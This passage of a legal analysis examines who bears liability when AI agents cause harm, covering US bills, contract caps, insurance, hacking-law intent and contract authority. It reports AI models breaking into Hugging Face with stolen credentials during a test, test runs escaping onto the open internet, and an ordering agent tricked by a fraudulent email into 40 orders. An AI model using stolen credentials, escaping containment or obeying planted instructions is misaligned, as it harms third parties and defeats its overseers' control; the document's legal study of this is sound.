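Lawsuits may also discourage research that makes AI safer. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, expects the threat of liability to deter developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, since their findings can become evidence against them. A careful lawyer might advise a client not to produce a document like OpenAI's calculation about its monitor. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' safety work before harm occurs. Strict liability would weaken Ramakrishnan's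 objection to liability, because developers would have to pay whether or not they knew of the risk. But evidence that they knew could still lead to punitive damages.

*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2 December 2026) concluded that essential gaps remain, especially for model developers. The three routes to liability support this conclusion. Vicarious liability falls on the deployer. In negligence, the developer is often several contracts away from the injured person and did not choose the agent's tools or permissions. In product liability, the developer can argue that it supplied only a component.

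Herbosch separates people who choose to rely on an agent from people who have no say in its use, which helps settle how far strict liability should extend. Deployers can compare products, set limits and negotiate a contract, so they need its protection least. Hugging Face and Shambaugh could do none of those things. The case for making developers strictly liable is strongest when an agent harms such third parties, particularly where the harmful action originated with the model and the deployer had not made it more likely.

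### Three bills in Congress

Three American proposals would change who is liable, and they use different standards.

| | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Senators Hawley and Murphy | Representative Trahan | Senators Durbin and Hawley |
| Status | Introduced around 1 October 2026 | Discussion draft, 7 October 2026 | Introduced September 2025 |
| Who is liable | Operators and developers of agents | Developers | Developers, and deployers who modify or misuse a system |
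| Standard | Operators: knowing that the agent would recklessly cause damage. Developers: lacking reasonable safeguards when they knew or should have known that the agent could hack | Strict: liable even with reasonable care | Product liability: bad design, poor warnings, a broken express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous defect |
| Harm covered | Hacking | Harm that agents cause to third parties | Harm from AI systems generally |

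The Hawley–Murphy bill would amend the federal hacking law to add civil and criminal liability, according to Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The fullest account of its standards is a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. The standard for developers is close to negligence. It would suit a case like the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills and so knew about them. The dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable. The bill would not help Shambaugh or the parts company, since nobody hacked them.

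Lori Trahan's draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act (Targeted News Service) would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). According to Stanciuc, developers would be liable even if they took reasonable care. The draft is the closest of the three to Weil's position. A developer would no longer benefit from showing that it had followed good practice, so its main defence would be that its agent had not caused the harm.

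The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office. That would end the argument over whether software is a product, but the injured person would still have to prove a defect. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that one ground for a claim is that a reasonable alternative design was available. Deployers could ask a court to drop them from a case if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). This is a sensible way to direct claims to the company that can fix the product without leaving the injured person with no one to collect from.

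The Future of Life Institute's proposal for strict liability is narrower than Trahan's draft. It would make only developers of frontier models liable, and only for catastrophic harm, and victims would not have to prove a defect (Future of Life Institute (2026)). Small developers would therefore face no liability under the proposal, but it would also not help most people whom agents harm.

Any of these bills would face opposition. Roll Call reports that Hawley's call for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. The two Senate bills lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, and Trahan still has to introduce hers.

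### Contracts, insurers and defendants who cannot pay

A customer with a valid legal claim against the vendor may still recover little, because business software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. If the parts company pays €1,000 a month for its ordering agent, the vendor would owe at most €12,000 under such a cap, or about 6% of the loss.

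Such terms are reasonable between companies that can bargain, and they keep prices down. They are harder to defend when a small customer has to accept a large supplier's standard terms. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would void business contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability to others, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations". The new EU directive bars manufacturers from using a contract to limit their liability to an injured individual. A contract also cannot normally bind someone who never agreed to it, so contractual limits on liability matter most to deployers.

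Insurance is supposed to pay when a company owes more than it can afford, but some policies now exclude harm caused by AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. A deployer may not notice such a clause until it files a claim.

Older insurance policies can have unintended gaps. Liability insurance covers what a company owes to others, so it would not repay the parts company's own loss. Fraud insurance might, but some of these policies pay only if the fraudster tricked an employee, and no employee read the email on the night of the 40 orders.

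A company with too few assets to cover the harm its agent could cause may be unable to compensate victims fully, and it also has less incentive to prevent that harm. Suppose a company worth €10 million runs an agent with a 1% chance each year of causing €1 billion of harm. The expected harm is €10 million a year. But the company cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only €100,000 a year, and it has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

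Even rich developers could not pay for the largest harms. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil gives the example of a system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the developer, no plausible insurance policy would cover them, and most victims would receive nothing. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes compulsory liability insurance for training and deploying advanced AI, which would give insurers a reason to inspect safeguards before anyone was hurt. But insurers need data on past accidents to set a price, which they have for cars but not for agents, and even compulsory insurance would not cover the full damages in the worst case.

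### Who bears the €196,000

The fraudulent supplier owes the parts company all of its money back. If the company can't find the supplier, it can recover much less through other routes.

| Claim by the parts company | Main obstacle | Likely recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract by the vendor | The company must show that the vendor promised more than it delivered, and the contract limits damages | €0 to €12,000 |
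| Negligence by the vendor | The loss is purely financial, the company set no daily cap, and the contract's limit may apply here too | Usually nothing |
| Negligence by the model developer | The loss is purely financial, and the developer did not design the agent | Nothing |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The claimant is a company, and the loss is purely financial | Nothing |
| Vicarious liability | The deployer is the party that pays, and here it is also the victim | Nothing |

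If a court did accept the negligence claim and found the vendor and the parts company equally to blame, the vendor's share would be €98,000. A valid contractual limit on negligence claims would bring it back to €12,000.

The American bills would not change much, even if the company were in the United States. The orders involved no hacking, and the CLAIM Act is aimed at harm to third parties. The AI LEAD Act is more promising because its liability provisions refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but the company would have to show that the agent was defective, not just badly configured.

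Better records would not change who bears the loss either. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) reports that Google's Agent Payments Protocol records what each participant saw during a transaction, but that this does not help a customer whose agent bought something the customer had not approved. The parts company's records would show that the agent read a convincing email and placed orders within its limit. Under contract law, whether those orders bound the company depends on the authority it had given the agent. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Agentic AI Part II* makes the same point about consumers.

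The parts company would probably bear at least €184,000. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* asks whether users and small businesses with little technical expertise should carry all such risks. In this case the answer is mostly yes, because capping a night's spending takes no expertise and only the company knew how much it normally spent in a night. The answer would be different if the vendor had advertised that the agent could recognise fraudulent suppliers. The company would then have had a reason to rely on the agent, and a contract limiting the vendor's liability to €12,000 would leave the company with most of the loss caused by the vendor's false promise.

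## Crimes and contracts that depend on a person's intention

Civil liability depends mostly on what a person or company did, while criminal liability also depends on what they knew and wanted. A guest who leaves a party with someone else's umbrella, believing it to be their own, has not stolen it, even though the owner has still lost it. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* describes the guilty mind, or mens rea, as what separates wrongful acts from innocent ones in most cases.

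Most ordinary US crimes require the defendant to have acted "knowingly", according to Just Security. The defendant must have been aware of the facts that made the act criminal, but need not have known it was illegal. Some offences require "wilful" conduct, meaning that the defendant also intended to break the law.

Outcomes in contract law can also depend on states of mind, such as whether a seller knew that the buyer had misread the price. These rules work well for ordinary tools, because a person decides how to use the tool. But an agent can choose an action that nobody ordered, expected or knew about until afterwards.

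### The US hacking law, element by element

The main federal hacking law in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its basic offence applies to whoever intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation, or beyond it, and obtains information. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face during a test are a good example for examining the intent requirement, because nobody told them to access Hugging Face.

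Some of the elements are easy to prove. "Protected computer" covers almost any machine connected to the internet, and the models copied data. They also plainly lacked authorisation, because they got in with stolen credentials. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter off-limits parts of a computer, but not when they misuse information they are allowed to reach.

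The word "whoever" is harder to apply to an AI agent. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled on it in *Amazon v. Perplexity* on 4 August 2026. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out, and Perplexity declined to send the label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court held that "whoever" means a person and that the assistant, however advanced, is a tool. It therefore lifted a preliminary order against Perplexity. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place in September.

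If software cannot "access" a computer in the legal sense, some person or company must have done so. The court chose the user, because the user's own browser exchanged data with Amazon while Perplexity's servers only sent the browser directions. Ropes & Gray warn that the result might differ for an agent that contacts other people's servers directly. The court also said it was not creating a new legal regime for agents. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) concludes that the challenge is working out which person accessed the computer. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI is the obvious candidate, since it developed the models, ran them and set the task.

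A prosecution would probably fail on the remaining requirement, "intentionally". OpenAI wanted its models to solve hacking exercises, and no employee decided that they should enter Hugging Face's systems. The Department of Justice's policy is to charge someone with unauthorised access only if they knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI's staff linked its models to the breach only a week later.

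*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, as saying he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Kiran Raj, another former official, thinks it would be hard to attribute an agent's intention to the company.

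Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the breach, the report would read like an indictment containing the defendant's own confession. Gabriel Weil, as reported by Stanciuc, warns more broadly that when an agent does what would be a crime for a person, there may be nobody to hold liable. That seems right for crimes that require intention, but it is too strong for civil claims, since Hugging Face could sue for negligence without proving that anyone meant to break in.

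US officials are still looking mainly for human wrongdoers. A June 2026 executive order directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. In September the FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested that the bureau would focus on people who create models to commit crimes. Neither policy covers a company whose test went wrong.

### Recklessness

One possible fix is to punish the reckless decision to run a dangerous agent. A person is reckless if they know of a serious risk and take it anyway without good reason. The CFAA already uses the term, and Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, think it could support a case against a developer that switches off safeguards and leaves a highly capable model a way to reach the internet.

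The difficulty is where the word appears in the statute. Each of the Act's several offences requires a state of mind for particular elements.

| Offence | State of mind about the access | State of mind about the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Intentional | None required |
| Fraud | Knowing, with intent to defraud | Covered by the intent to defraud |
| Sending damaging code | Access not required, but the sending must be knowing | Intentional |
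| Reckless damage | Intentional | Reckless |
| Damage and loss | Intentional | None required |

A prosecutor can rely on recklessness about damage only after proving that somebody intended the access. The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite also involve intended access. An appeals court upheld Robert Morris's conviction for releasing a program in 1988 that copied itself across university, government and military computers. Morris gave the program no further directions after releasing it, but he had written it to enter other people's machines. In a 2021 case against Porsche, the court let a claim proceed over a remote software update that caused unintended damage, but Porsche had meant to send the update to the cars. In both cases a human chose the access and misjudged the consequences, whereas no human chose the access at Hugging Face.

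A legislature could close this gap by making it an offence to release or test an agent recklessly. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar gap. Recklessness about damage can be enough, but the offender must still know that the act is unauthorised. In *OpenAI’s autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, Mishcon de Reya asks whether reckless or negligent release of a harmful system should be a crime.

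Such an offence would fit the facts of July 2026 fairly well, since OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet and let the tests continue. Companies that keep good records would also be better placed to defend themselves. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to write down each decision to reduce safeguards, who approved it and which containment they relied on, because a documented risk analysis can be a defence. The same document could also become the prosecution's strongest evidence if it shows that someone described the danger and a manager went ahead regardless.

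### What a company knows

A second approach is to argue that companies now know what their agents might do. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, argues that the first company to have such an incident could claim ignorance, but that after a second, third or fourth, companies "can't say that anymore".

Anthropic's review found three escapes onto the open internet in 141,006 test runs. If a developer carried out as many runs again and the rate stayed the same, the chance of at least one escape would be 1 − (1 − 3/141,006)^141,006, or about 95%. The developer could therefore be almost certain that some run would escape. But the chance for any particular run would be about 1 in 47,000, and nobody could predict which run would escape or whose computer it would reach.

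Criminal liability generally depends on the particular act. A builder of many skyscrapers can be nearly sure that a worker will die on one of them, but the law does not treat the builder as having killed that worker knowingly. Kajunju's argument is therefore strong for recklessness but weak for knowledge.

Companies can commit crimes through their staff, and US courts have sometimes added together what different employees knew, which would help to prove a company's knowledge in some cases. One OpenAI team saw unauthorised internet access in May, and on-call staff dismissed an alert in June. Together, those facts amount to knowledge that the test environment leaked, but not that agents were inside Hugging Face. The company's legal position would be very different if an employee had seen the agents there and let the run continue.

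### Judging the act by an objective standard

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two law professors at Yale, would stop searching for a guilty mind. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the premise that AI agents, at least present ones, lack intentions in the human sense. A law that requires intention might then give immunity to anyone who uses a program to do the work. They propose two substitutes:

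- The law should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.
- Where a human would be liable only for recklessness, knowledge or purpose, the people who design, maintain and use the program should have to meet a standard of reasonable care.

Their main argument is that the law considers a person's state of mind largely to protect liberty, and a program has no liberty to protect. People who fear punishment for honest mistakes also avoid innocent and valuable acts, but a program does not hold back out of fear. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for instance, the Supreme Court required proof that a person prosecuted for online threats understood that the messages were threatening, so that others would not censor themselves. They also argue that people should not be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with software.

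This argument is persuasive for compensation and for fines on companies. It is much less persuasive for prison sentences, because the defendant would be an engineer or a manager who, unlike an AI agent, has liberty to lose and can be deterred from useful work. Ayres and Balkin apply the argument to defamation and copyright, where the usual result is a payment.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) lists factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a specific legal purpose. It then attributes that conduct to people, without making the system a legal person. The paper relies partly on experiments in which agents held on to goals and formed strategies. Its method could identify the Hugging Face breach as a deliberate break-in, which is how it looks to most people who read the logs, but a court would still need a reason to punish a particular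 human for it.

Courts are unlikely to make either change to criminal law themselves, because the rule of lenity tells them to read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The Ninth Circuit relied on that rule in the Perplexity case, fearing that a wider reading would turn ordinary people who use an AI browser into criminals.

The Hawley–Murphy bill in Congress would hold developers to a standard close to negligence in both criminal and civil cases. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, 葉 reports. Negligence is an unusually low threshold for a prison sentence. It would be better to fine companies for negligence and imprison only individuals who were reckless or worse. Bailey doubts that rewriting the CFAA for agents would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. Congress could meet that objection by making it an offence to recklessly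 release any program likely to break into computers.

Another proposal, from O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) in *Law-Following AI*, is to design agents to obey human laws, since agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal for a person. An agent that refused to use stolen credentials would have prevented the breach. But when such a design fails, it is still unclear whom to punish.

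### Authority to make a contract

Contract law is easier to apply to agents because it already relies on objective standards. Courts usually interpret a party's words and conduct as a reasonable person would, so a buyer who privately had doubts is still bound. A company can also break a contract without meaning to. The data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public data from LinkedIn was not access without authorisation under the CFAA, but it later accepted a $500,000 judgment after a court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

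Long before AI, "agent" was the legal word for someone who acts on behalf of another, called the principal. The principal is bound by contracts the agent had authority to make. Frankfurt Kurnit set out how that authority can arise:

- Actual authority comes from what the principal tells the agent, or from what the task and past practice imply. For software, the evidence would be instructions, settings and permissions.
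- Apparent authority comes from what the principal shows outsiders. If a shop puts an agent on its website to agree refunds, customers can reasonably assume that the agent may do so.
- Ratification happens afterwards, when the principal learns of an unauthorised deal and knowingly keeps its benefits.

Software is not a legal person, so strictly it cannot hold authority. Legislators dealt with most of that problem a generation ago. The US E-SIGN Act of 2000 defines an "electronic agent" as an automated means of acting or responding without a person reviewing the action or response at the time. Baker McKenzie explains that nobody can deny a contract legal effect solely because such a program helped to form it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Under Connecticut's statute, which Ayres and Balkin cite, two programs can form a contract "even if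 no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did.

These laws allow a contract to be formed without a human involved, but they don't settle when an action is "attributable" to someone. This was easy to decide when programs followed fixed rules, such as reordering paper when stock fell below ten boxes. It is harder when an agent interprets a vague instruction, because the deployer may have authorised the goal but not the method.

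### Whose knowledge counts

The leading case on automated contracts is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that set its own prices. One night in 2017 a fault in Quoine's systems cut off the market data. B2C2's program fell back on an extreme price that its programmer had set for such an event, and other customers' accounts automatically bought at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

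Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake, a doctrine under which a contract can fail if one side was badly mistaken about a basic term and the other side knew it. But no human on either side was thinking about the trades when they happened. According to Solicitors Journal, the majority looked to the programmer's state of mind when writing the program. The programmer did not know then that anyone would trade at that price by mistake, so the contracts stood. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning of the circumstances.

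The majority's test suits a program that always gives the same output for the same input, because its programmer has in effect made every decision in advance. Nobody has made the decisions in advance for an agent built on a language model. Suppose a supplier means to list a motor at €490 but types €4.90. The parts company's ordering agent writes in its reasoning that the price is probably an error, then orders 1,000 motors, worth €490,000, for €4,900, which is just within its spending limit.

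If a human buyer had done this, there would probably be no contract, since a company generally counts as knowing what its employees learn while handling a deal. Under the majority's approach, it is unclear whose knowledge counts when software does the buying. The model developer's engineers had never heard of the motor, the vendor's programmers had written the software around the model months earlier, and the head of purchasing was asleep. If only these people's knowledge counts, the parts company keeps the bargain because it used software, an advantage of the kind Ayres and Balkin want to prevent.

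A court could treat the deployer as knowing whatever the agent read and wrote. That would work here, but an agent's written reasoning does not always match what it does, and a deployer could escape this rule by not keeping records. Lord Mance's test avoids both problems because it depends on what a reasonable buyer would see, and any reasonable buyer would see that a €490 motor does not cost €4.90. His test fits agents better than the majority's, although the majority's is still the law in Singapore for fixed programs.

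No court appears to have decided the point for agents. Two documents from 2026 discuss responsibility for them. IMDA published a paper in May, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers, issued a non-binding statement on AI harms in English law in July. According to Solicitors Journal, both documents conclude that contract and negligence law could deal with many cases but would need some adaptation.

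### When a payment is unauthorised

The protection that banks give to victims of card theft may not cover a consumer whose agent buys the wrong thing. It applies to "unauthorised" payments, and the existing definitions of that word assume that another person made the payment.

Under the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which covers debit cards and bank transfers, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit. A consumer who reports it promptly loses at most $50. But if the consumer gave someone the means of access to the account, that person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank that the person's authority has ended.

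Both ways of describing an agent therefore disadvantage the consumer using it. If the agent is a tool, as the Ninth Circuit said in a different context, the consumer started the transfer. If the agent's provider started it instead, the consumer had given the provider access. The rule for credit cards does not protect the consumer much better, since a payment made with apparent authority counts as authorised. Frankfurt Kurnit consider it an open question when an agent's actions bind the consumer, and expect the answer to depend on the permissions given and the confirmations built into the purchase.

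| What happened | Is the payment unauthorised? |
|---|---|
| The agent bought the wrong item within its limits | Probably not |
| The agent ignored a spending limit its user had set | Arguable, but giving it access counts against the user |
| A web page tricked the agent into revealing card details, and a thief used them | Probably yes, since the thief never had authority |
| A web page tricked the agent into paying a fraudster itself | Unclear |
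| The agent paid after its user had told the bank to end its access | Yes |

EU law gives the consumer stronger initial protection. A payment is authorised only if the payer consented in the way agreed with the bank, and the bank's record that someone used the right credentials is not necessarily enough to prove consent. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. However, a customer who was grossly negligent with security details can lose the refund, and a bank could argue that giving an agent a banking password counts as gross negligence.

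Rights that come from the sale itself don't depend on who placed the order, so they still apply when an agent buys something. EU consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. This right does not cover hotel rooms or concert tickets for a fixed date, which are the kinds of things people ask agents to book. American consumers have no general federal right to return online purchases and depend largely on the shop's policy.

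Legislators could resolve much of this by treating a payment as unauthorised if it falls outside limits that the consumer set and can prove. Banks would object, with some justification, to paying for mistakes by software they did not choose. But they could recover the money from the agent's provider, which is better placed to make its product respect a limit.

### The 40 orders

Each of the 40 orders was within the limit the parts company had set, so the agent had actual authority for each one considered separately. The company could argue that its instruction carried an implied limit, because a sensible employee would not think that permission to buy parts included spending €196,000 overnight with one supplier. That argument is weak for the first order and fairly good for the fortieth, and a court would have to decide where between them the agent's authority ended.

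It hardly matters against this supplier, because a victim of fraud can cancel the resulting contract. The company can therefore cancel all 40 contracts and demand its money back. It should do so as soon as it learns of the orders, and should not use any parts that arrive, because keeping them could ratify the contracts.

The company would be worse off if the supplier were honest and a stranger had sent the false email about a shortage. A regular supplier that knew nothing about the email and had filled the agent's orders for months could reasonably believe that the agent had authority to place the 40 orders. The contracts would then probably bind the company, unless the supplier realised, or perhaps should have realised, that 40 orders in one night were a mistake. A daily limit in the agent's settings would not change this unless the company had told its suppliers about it.

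The payments were probably authorised too. The American protection covers only consumers, and under EU law a business can agree with its bank to waive some of its refund rights.

The supplier who sent the false email committed fraud, even though no human read it. US wire fraud depends on the scheme and the fraudster's intent, so it does not require a human victim who believed the lie. Britain's Fraud Act 2006 expressly covers false statements submitted to a machine, with or without human involvement. Legislators rewrote the older fraud laws because those laws had been drafted on the assumption that a person would receive the false statement.

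Nobody else seems to have committed an offence. The company, the vendor and the model developer may have been careless, but none of them knew about the fraud, and the agent entered only systems it was allowed to use.

Suppose instead that the agent, looking for the missing part, had found a leaked password and used it to search a competitor's stock records. An employee who did that would have broken the hacking law. Because only the agent chose to do it, probably no one at the company would have broken that law. But if the head of purchasing read the log the next morning and let the agent carry on, the company could no longer say that nobody knew what the agent was doing.
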